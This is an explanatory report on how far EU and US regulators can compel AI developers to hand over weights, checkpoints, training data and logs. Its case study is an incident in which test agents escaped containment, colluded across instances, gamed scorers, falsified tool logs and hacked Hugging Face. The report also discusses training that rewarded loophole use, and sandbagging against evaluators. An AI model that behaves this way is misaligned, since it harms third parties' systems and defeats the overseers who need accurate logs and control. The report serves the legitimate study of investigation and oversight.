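# Regulators' legal powers to compel model weights, training data and logs from AI developers

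## What an investigator needs from a developer, and the kinds of legal power that could get it

When an AI model causes serious harm, the company that trained it holds most of the evidence about why. Governments have long had legal powers to make companies hand over evidence, and in the second half of 2026 regulators in Brussels, Washington and California began to use them on the developers of the most capable models. The scope of these powers is unsettled. A regulator may be able to demand a company's emails but have no clear right to the model itself or its training data.

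That material matters because a harmful act by a model can have several sources. The instructions may have been bad, someone may have connected the model to tools it should not have had, or a user may have set out to misuse it. The model may also have learned the behaviour in training. A developer or operator can quickly rewrite a bad instruction, but a learned tendency stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Attribution to training means showing that a failure came from what the model learned, and not from its prompt, tools, user or operator.

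### The records and what each can show

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. They are useful to an investigator mainly because whoever holds them can run the model and watch what it does. Nobody can identify a model's tendencies just by looking at the numbers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Developers save checkpoints partly so they can resume training after a crash, and each one is a working model.

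Training data is the text, images, code and human or machine feedback that the model learned from. Much of that learning consists of predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The tasks, tools and scoring rules form a reinforcement-learning environment. The scoring rules deserve as much attention as the tasks, because a rule that gives high scores to unwanted behaviour trains the model to repeat it.

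Logs record the requests people or programs sent to a model, and the model's reasoning, outputs and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers call this text the chain of thought. Developers keep logs of customers' use, internal tests and training.

An investigator would normally start with the logs, which show whether a user asked for the harmful act and what the model wrote just before it. But a log covers only one occasion, so it cannot show whether the model behaves that way regularly.

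To find out why a model behaved as it did, the investigator needs to run the weights in the same situation and then in altered ones, with a different prompt or fewer tools. If the behaviour persists through those changes, the prompt and the tools are poor explanations for it. Rare behaviour takes many runs to catch. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of independent runs, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or around 3,000 runs for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

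Checkpoints help show when in training the behaviour became more common. Suppose it turns up in one run in a thousand at one checkpoint and in one in twenty at the next. Something in the training between the two strengthened it, and the investigator can search the data and scoring rules from that period for episodes that rewarded it. The best way to confirm the cause would be to return to the earlier checkpoint, remove the suspect tasks or change how they are scored, and train again. If the behaviour then fails to appear, those tasks very probably taught it. Retraining takes a lot of computing power and an environment that still works.

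Anthropic, another developer, has run something like the reverse experiment. It repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on Fortune's reporting. The model then broke rules more readily in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment.

### The Hugging Face incident

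Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, with some of the usual safeguards off, in a computing environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. The models ran as agents, using software tools to work through their tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. No human had directed them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product run here without its usual protections.

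OpenAI let two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and Redwood Research (which works on AI safety), investigate the agents' conduct. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the groups counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

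OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. It found that cheating on tasks had increased over the training runs that led to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more frequent during one of the runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that this grew out of legitimate training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool.

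These conclusions rest mainly on logs. OpenAI reviewed records of the July tests and of the reinforcement-learning runs behind the models, using automated reviews of the chain of thought to look for misconduct across millions of runs. Training logs can partly stand in for a comparison of checkpoints because they show the model's conduct at every stage. But if the later tasks were harder, or more of them were broken, cheating could rise in the logs even though the model's underlying tendency had not changed. Giving the same tasks to successive checkpoints would show whether it had, which OpenAI's published graphs of misconduct rates over the course of training do not. OpenAI's wording is suitably careful in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says the reinforcement of probing "may have contributed" to what the research model did later.

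Some of the evidence also suggests that training was not the cause, or not the only one. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A different test might not have provoked the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its consumer product. The scoring of the July test may also have mattered. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or cheated and got caught.

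METR and Redwood could not settle any of this because their agreed scope with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages, but they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had by then deactivated and encrypted. Their reading of the logs still led to a different explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to steal, but METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about learning how the automated scorer worked, because many agents had already found a way to produce the answers.

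METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool activity in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications looked like small tests and were easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The transcripts were also so long, often millions of words or word fragments each, that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. A regulator that obtained the same logs would face the same problem.

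### The kinds of power

A public body could obtain such records through seven legal or quasi-legal routes. The details of each route vary by country, but its general form is fairly consistent.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can yield | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The developer, once an event meets the law's definition | The developer's own account of the event | A fine or other civil penalty |
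| Request for information | The regulator, in writing | The documents, data or answers that the request describes | A fine, usually from the regulator itself |
| Subpoena | An agency, prosecutor or court | Existing documents and things, and often written answers or sworn testimony | A court order to comply, then punishment for contempt |
| Evaluation access | The regulator, sometimes through experts it appoints | The chance to run and test the model | A fine, or limits on selling the model |
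| Inspection of premises | The regulator, often with a warrant or formal decision | Copies of what inspectors find on site | A fine, or entry with police help |
| Preservation duty | A statute, an official notice or the prospect of a lawsuit | Nothing new, but the record survives | Penalties for destruction; a court may assume that the lost record was damaging |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Usually nothing |

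A duty to report requires the least work from the state, but it lets the developer decide first whether an event counts and how to describe it. An outside demand can uncover more. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its complaint alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in testing and had made 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News. These are one party's claims in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents gives little information about their causes.

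Requests for information and subpoenas can differ in what happens when a company refuses to comply. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can itself fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the developer can then challenge the fine in court (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A US agency with a subpoena generally has to persuade a judge to enforce it before any penalty follows, so a developer with a plausible legal objection can withhold the records while the court considers it. The most relevant US version here is the civil investigative demand, which an agency issues before any lawsuit and which can cover documents, tangible things, written answers and testimony.

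Handing over weights also differs from giving access to a model. A subpoena for "things" might in principle reach a copy of the weights, but the agency would then need the hardware to run them and the security to prevent their theft, and many agencies have neither. Evaluation access avoids both problems because the model can stay on the developer's machines while officials or their experts test it. In an attribution inquiry, though, testing the current model shows only whether the behaviour recurs. Officials also need to test earlier checkpoints to learn when it appeared, and to see the training environments to learn what rewarded it.

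Inspection can turn up records that nobody had thought to ask for, so it is valuable when a regulator suspects concealment. AI developers are hard to inspect because their weights and logs are usually stored in data centres, often another company's, far from the offices where staff work. Inspectors would need log-ins and someone to explain the file system more than physical entry to the premises.

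The other powers depend on a preservation duty, because a developer cannot hand over a checkpoint it has already deleted, but the duty produces no evidence by itself. Voluntary agreement can produce a lot of evidence quickly, as METR's six days at OpenAI did, although OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the published text.

### Four questions to ask of any power

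A statute that looks broad may still fail to get an investigator a particular checkpoint from a particular company. Four questions help identify where it would fail.

1. Does the power name the record? Some laws mention source code or training data outright. Others speak of "information" or "documents", and a developer can argue that a file of weights is neither. The demands that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 seek documents on safety incidents and safeguards, by the account in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Such papers may describe a training run without containing any part of it.

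2. Does it cover this developer and this model? Laws on AI often apply only above a certain amount of computing power, or only once a model is on the market. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover it.

3. Does the record still exist? By late July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives, and it later moved their checkpoints to restricted storage. That was the company's own decision, taken in the middle of a crisis. Other records were already incomplete: resets of the computing environment had left small gaps in many of the transcripts that METR received.

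4. Has anyone used the power? Until a regulator makes a demand and a developer resists it, nobody knows how a court will read the words. The Commission confirmed its first information requests to model developers on 29 August 2026, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reported, and California's attorney general had served a subpoena on OpenAI by early October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Both are recent enough that the hard disputes, over weights and training environments, may still lie ahead.

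## Four views of what regulators can compel and what they should be able to compel

Regulators, legislators and developers disagree about how much evidence the law can already compel from AI companies, and about how much it should. Most people hold more than one of four views. The first is that existing powers are enough if regulators use them. The second is that those powers have gaps that only new law can close. People who hold the third expect agreements with developers to yield more information, and sooner, than compulsion. The fourth, held especially by developers, is that any compulsion must be narrow because the records are valuable and dangerous to copy.

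### Existing powers are enough if regulators use them

The European Commission is the most prominent holder of this view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the EU's rules "fully fit for purpose" in an AFP report that The New Indian Express carried in October 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, repeatedly said much the same about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the following week, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

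One view is that it is too early to call the Commission's powers under the AI Act inadequate. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the Commission can enforce that duty with fines or even a ban. A regulator has to see how a company went about this to judge whether it has complied, so the Act also lets the Commission demand information and test models. A draft regulation of March 2026 specified that testing could extend to the weights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 and has not yet used most of them.

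By early October the EU had sent more than 30 requests for information, and Regnier said that the rules had already forced companies to hand over some information, although he declined to give details. The recipients included Chinese companies. According to Virkkunen in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about 10 companies received questions on security, and about 20 received questions on copyright and the data they had used for training, which is a much weaker demand than asking for the data itself.

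The requests about recent incidents come closer to the evidence an investigator would need. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays from the same report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Independent scientists who advise the AI Office contributed questions about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed, according to *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, November 2026).

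The word "every" helps the Commission's case because it extends the inquiry beyond the incidents the companies chose to publish. But a company could answer all of these questions in writing without handing over any checkpoints or training environments. The legal force of the letters is also uncertain. The Commission can send a simple request or issue a formal decision, and in October Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that outsiders did not know which form the letters took.

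Much depends on whether regulators use their powers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, joined other groups in July 2026 in urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, since only about 35 of its staff worked on enforcement. A Commission official said that 34 of the office's 145 staff worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. AFP put the total at around 125 in October. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

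Regulators may lack political will more than they lack staff. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump had already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. New legislation would not remove that reluctance, which supports the view that using the existing powers matters more than extending them.

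In the United States, the equivalent argument relies on the FTC's general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. On this view, the statute covers AI without mentioning it, because a company that misleads customers about the safety of its model is committing a kind of deception that the agency has always pursued. In November 2023 the FTC's commissioners voted to authorise compulsory demands in investigations of AI products and services under existing law. When the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, it again assumed that existing law was sufficient.

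### The powers leave gaps that only new law can close

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, was a lead negotiator of the AI Act. In autumn 2026, he and three fellow members warned of "legislative gaps". They argued that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and so would leave Europeans unprotected from an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The Commission rejects that reading.

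Their other complaint is that the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules. The abandoned proposal is relevant here because it was partly about evidence. The directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have let courts order a company to disclose and preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise. When CEPS, a Brussels think tank, planned a task force on AI liability, it included a session on how hard it is for victims to prove causation and get technical evidence from AI providers.

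In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, gives his personal view that a clear liability framework is the largest missing piece of European AI regulation. Voss has also spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Reviving the old proposal would probably not be enough. The "high-risk" category was based mainly on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, so a research model under test would most likely have fallen outside it. The proposal would also have helped people who sue, and only indirectly regulators who want to investigate.

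The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, focuses on more specific gaps. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the Commission's plan to list weights and hosting infrastructure among what its evaluators may access, partly because an explicit list reduces the risk of long legal battles. This suggests that FLI did not think the Act's own wording was safe from challenge.

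FLI also thinks that testing a model only through an API, the interface that takes requests and returns outputs, can miss important risks. It cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance by the model, and that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. FLI therefore wanted the Commission to be able to test versions of a model without its safety mitigations, as well as the customer version.

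It also pointed out a weakness in the penalties in its feedback. The Act and the draft both refer to periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but neither sets out the grounds for imposing them, the procedure or the maximum. Without such payments, a rich company could choose to pay a single fine rather than hand over its records.

Even with all of FLI's changes, an investigator would have only some of what they need to trace a model's behavior to its training. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do without them, and in practice it might be an earlier checkpoint. FLI's feedback was about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and FLI did not ask for training data or reinforcement-learning environments.

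In September 2026 a bipartisan group of ten members of the US House of Representatives, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They added that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. This example supports their case better than a complaint about secrecy would, because even an honest company with a duty to report cannot tell a regulator about an incident it has not noticed. The letter referred to dozens of bipartisan bills but did not single out one that would give officials access to models or training records.

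### Agreement gets more, and gets it sooner

Negotiated access can avoid legal disputes over documents. A developer that agrees to cooperate can open a model to testers before release and lend them engineers who know its systems, and nobody first has to establish that a statute covers the model. Government safety institutes rely on this arrangement for much of their work, and OpenAI used it when it let METR and Redwood examine its agents after the July incident.

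Events in May 2026 seemed to support the argument. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement, had already examined Mythos directly.

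This episode shows less than it may seem to, because the Commission had no enforcement powers over these developers in May. Both public bodies were negotiating, and one did better. The episode also illustrates critics' main objection to voluntary access, that the developer chooses who gets it. AFP later reported that the EU had needed months to test Mythos, and linked the delay to US export-control orders. A formal demand from the Commission might well have met the same obstacle, since a company cannot easily comply with one government's demand if doing so breaks another's rules.

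State legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois each wrote an AI safety law for their state, and Didech's requires third-party safety auditors. In September 2026 they called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act and believed the companies had the necessary technical expertise. They added that the pact should not replace state, federal or international action.

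The EU has tried to combine voluntary and compulsory measures. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet compulsory duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, but the Commission could still request information from it. Meta was among the companies that received such a request, according to press reports that Uuk cited in his interview with Jahangir.

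### Compulsion must be narrow

The case for narrow powers is strongest for weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. A model dangerous enough to interest a regulator is also likely to interest criminals and foreign intelligence services. A Politico journalist asked Regnier about this problem in May 2026, when the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a Commission department could each have been given access to OpenAI's model. He replied only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions.

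Developers also regard their training methods and data as trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued in federal court to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law violated the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak. The trade-secret objection is strongest against publication, which permanently destroys a secret. Disclosure to a regulator does less damage, provided that the regulator can keep the material confidential. The Commission's draft regulation contained detailed provisions on business secrets.

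Logs raise a further difficulty because they contain users' conversations. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it would break the company's privacy commitments to users. Most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and the same would be true in a safety investigation.

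These concerns still leave room for compelled access, but they favour testing on the developer's own machines, requests limited to a particular incident, and a judge's review before the developer hands over anything sensitive. The sharpest conflict with FLI is over whether the developer may monitor the testing. The Commission's draft would let it require a developer to switch off logging that could track an evaluation. FLI supports this because a company that can see the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. A developer worried about theft has reason to object, because it may need some of the same logs to detect whether anyone is copying the weights.

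### Where the views overlap, and where they part

OpenAI does not fit any one of these views. It has offered regulators access, gone to court to limit what it must keep, and, as Reuters reported, called in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules. These positions are compatible because a mandatory rule can still be narrow. Benifei wants new law, but he also thinks the AI Act correctly anticipated agents going rogue, and his immediate demand is for more technical staff and political backing at the AI Office. The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers also fall between enforcing existing law and passing new law. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, their November 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, recommends enforcing existing law effectively while letting regulation evolve. It also calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of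 the companies that make them, which is hard to reconcile with relying on those companies to offer access voluntarily.

Five disagreements remain, and they turn on law or evidence more than on general attitudes to regulation.

- How far do existing powers reach? The AI Act names source code among the means of access for evaluators but does not name weights, and the FTC's powers date from long before either question arose. Raw training data is a separate problem from both.

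- Do the powers cover unreleased models? Regnier says that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official put it more cautiously in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*: the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model escapes and affects that market. On either account something has to go wrong first. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of reach.

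- Must a developer keep the evidence? This has had much less attention than access. None of FLI's seven recommendations would require a company to retain old checkpoints or training environments.

- What does the US Constitution allow? Most of the leading developers are American, so limits on searches, compelled speech and the taking of property could restrict what US agencies obtain even under a broadly worded statute.

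- Does compulsion get more than agreement does? Published cases make this hard to judge, because a fair comparison needs a regulator that tried both on the same records. The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may come to supply one, if the Commission ever discloses what its formal requests added to the documents it had already been given.

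## Whether the EU AI Act reaches model weights and raw training data

The EU AI Act very probably allows the European Commission to examine the weights of a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its right to the model's training data is much less clear, because the articles on its investigative powers over these models do not mention training datasets. Article 2, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

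### The powers, from documents to fines

Under *Article 91* (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July 2026), the Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports among the material the Commission can request this way.

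Each request under Article 91 must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must then supply the information. On its face, the article makes every request binding, because it does not distinguish, as some of the Act's newer provisions do, between a simple request, which a company may decline, and a binding decision.

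The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the office to issue a request. The panel's rules, reproduced in SpringLex (2025), give the office two weeks to decide once the application is complete. The office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but must give reasons.

The main limit on Article 91 is that it can be used only to assess compliance. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked someone must ask about compliance instead, such as whether the developer properly assessed the risk that its training would encourage such attacks. This is fairly easy for the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers of less capable general-purpose models have fewer duties, and the same question might fall outside them.

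Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds:

- The information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient to assess whether the developer had complied.
- The AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

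Systemic risk, as defined alongside the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, is roughly a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The ground the Commission chooses affects how soon it can ask for access. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That is a fair reading of the compliance ground, which requires the Commission to try Article 91 first. The systemic risk ground has no such condition, and the Commission would most naturally use it after a serious incident. The AI Office may, but does not have to, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking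 for access.

Christoph explains that under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These remedies don't produce evidence directly, but a developer can offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding. A company that wanted to keep its model on the market might commit to opening training records that the Commission would have struggled to obtain by order.

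Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A small laboratory would face a maximum of €15 million, which could be far more than 3% of its revenue.

### How the Commission dealt with weights

Article 92 allows access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. A developer could therefore have offered the Commission access to its ordinary API and argued that it had complied.

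The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) leaves much less room for that argument. In an implementing regulation, the Commission sets detailed rules under a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission adopted this one on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August.

Article 2 of the regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, including access to model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as "internal access". Evaluators can also inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. The regulation does not define that state, but it presumably includes the text the model is working from and the internal values it computes. The Commission may also ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

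A developer can obstruct an evaluation without refusing it, for instance by limiting how many requests a tester may send. Such limits matter most when testing for rare behaviour, which takes thousands of runs to catch. The European Commission can now set minimum requirements for speed and throughput in its decision. The developer must also not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

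The regulation leaves the technical means and conditions of access to each decision, so the Commission could ask for a copy of the weights on its own hardware or for a secure session on the developer's hardware. A session is usually enough for an investigator, provided it allows the same freedom to run and alter the model as a copy would.

### Whether the implementing regulation goes too far

An implementing act can add detail to its parent law but cannot create new powers. CCIA Europe relied on this principle in April 2026 when it objected to a draft provision on interim measures, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency before opening formal proceedings. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants such powers only over AI systems, the products built around models. The Commission kept the provision.

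BSA (2026), a software-industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the fullest objection to including model weights. It accepted that the wording of Article 92 is "deliberately open-ended", but thought the draft went considerably further than the Act.

- RAND, a research organisation, has counted 38 ways to attack a model's weights.
- Governments elsewhere, some with weak security or hostile aims, could point to the EU's demand and make their own.
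- The EU's code of practice lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware, and does not require developers to give them the weights.
- The power to "modify" a system's state goes beyond evaluation and could let officials alter a live model.
- Developers often run their models on another company's cloud service, and may have no right to let officials into it.

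A secure session on the developer's machines addresses most of the complaint about theft. BSA itself suggested secure environments that leave the developer in control of the weights. The final regulation permits these but does not require them, so a developer would have to negotiate or litigate over the conditions of access.

The Commission has the stronger legal argument. Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a model consists of its weights and the code that runs them, so a list that includes weights describes what the Act already gives access to. Article 92 also requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the word "including" before "source code" shows that the legislators did not mean their examples to be complete.

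Article 92 must allow some inspection of a model's internals, because it names source code, which is no use to an evaluator who may only send prompts. A developer's argument against handing over weights is respectable, but it would rule out even that inspection. The developer would argue that access *through* an API or a tool means using the model, not handing over its most valuable component. It could add that the legislators named source code and would surely have named weights, which are more sensitive, if they had wanted the Commission to have them.

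Other parts of the list are more open to legal challenge. Cloud infrastructure is not obviously part of a model, especially when the developer does not own it. The power to demand employee-level access also has no clear limit, since some employees can change or delete a model. However, the final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a court could narrow an excessive demand without striking down the regulation.

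The Commission made some concessions between the March draft and the final text. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21, though CCIA Europe had wanted at least four weeks. The Commission can still make a developer switch off logging of an evaluation, but now only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The final text kept the provisions on access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and on employee-level access.

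### Training data, checkpoints and training environments

Article 2 of the regulation does not list raw training data, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments. The Commission could claim them under Article 92 as elements of the model, or under Article 91 as additional information.

The case for access under Article 92 starts from the European Commission's regulation, which requires developers to give access to "all the elements" of a model needed for the evaluation and leaves the list of kinds of access open-ended. Someone investigating systemic risk may well need to know whether training produced a dangerous tendency, because other models trained in the same way would probably share it. A demand for employee-level access might also cover the datasets and training environments, since some employees can open them.

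This reading has a serious weakness, because everything on the list is a way to run the model or look inside it, and none of it concerns how the developer made the model. Employee-level access is access *to the model*, which need not cover every file that its builders can open. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also refers to a model "trained with a large amount of data", which suggests that the data is used to make the model and is not part of it.

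Article 74 makes the weakness worse. It gives national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems. Because the legislators asked for datasets there but not in Article 92, a court could easily conclude that the omission was deliberate.

The Commission has a stronger case for access to checkpoints than to datasets, because each checkpoint is a working model with its own weights. It can argue that checkpoints are earlier states of the model under evaluation. The developer can reply that it never placed those earlier states on the market, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release. Uuk had asked for a clear right to test versions without safety mitigations, which would have strengthened the Commission's position, but the final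 text does not mention such versions.

Reinforcement-learning environments consist largely of software, and Article 92 mentions source code without limiting it to the code that runs the finished model. The Commission could therefore ask for the programs that set the model's tasks and scored its attempts, although the developer would argue that "source code" means the model's own code. If another AI model did the scoring, the Commission might have to investigate that model separately.

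Article 91 may be the better route for training records, because datasets and files of scores from a training run are information in the ordinary sense of the word. The European Commission's regulation indirectly supports this reading. Its rules on submitting evidence refer to "documents, technical documentation, source code or any other information", which implies that source code is a kind of information. If source code counts, a set of training tasks probably does too.

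The developer has two good replies. First, the Commission cannot widen a term in the Act through its own regulation. Second, "additional information" comes straight after the documentation that developers must prepare, so it probably means similar material, such as explanations, reports and answers to questions. Unlike these, a full training corpus can contain trillions of words, much of it other people's copyrighted or personal material, and the Commission would have to show why it needed all of it to assess compliance.

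Most of these disputes are likely to depend on whether the Commission's request is necessary. A demand for the whole corpus would probably fail, or at least take years to enforce. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer's own graphs had shown a jump in cheating during a particular fortnight, and it asked for the reinforcement-learning tasks from that fortnight, with their scoring rules and the attempts that earned high scores. That request would also produce little enough material for someone to read.

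For the pre-training text, the Commission could ask the developer to run specified searches and return the matches. It would then depend on the developer's honesty, although false or incomplete answers carry a fine. The Act's other source on training data is the summary of training content that developers must publish. A newspaper could use the summary to check whether its website was probably in the corpus, but the summary cannot show which task taught a model to break into computers.

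### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave the AI Office the right to interview staff, as press reports said, but only in investigations of AI *systems*. It left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged.

A system is the product a customer uses, which combines a model with instructions, tools and an interface. The rewritten Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI builds it on its own models. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The AI Office also takes over supervision of systems that form part of very large online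 platforms and search engines.

The new Article 75a gives the AI Office much stronger investigative powers over these systems than it has over models. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and seal rooms and records. They can also ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. If a company obstructs them, they can get police help. National law may require a judge to approve entry. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep data and documents.

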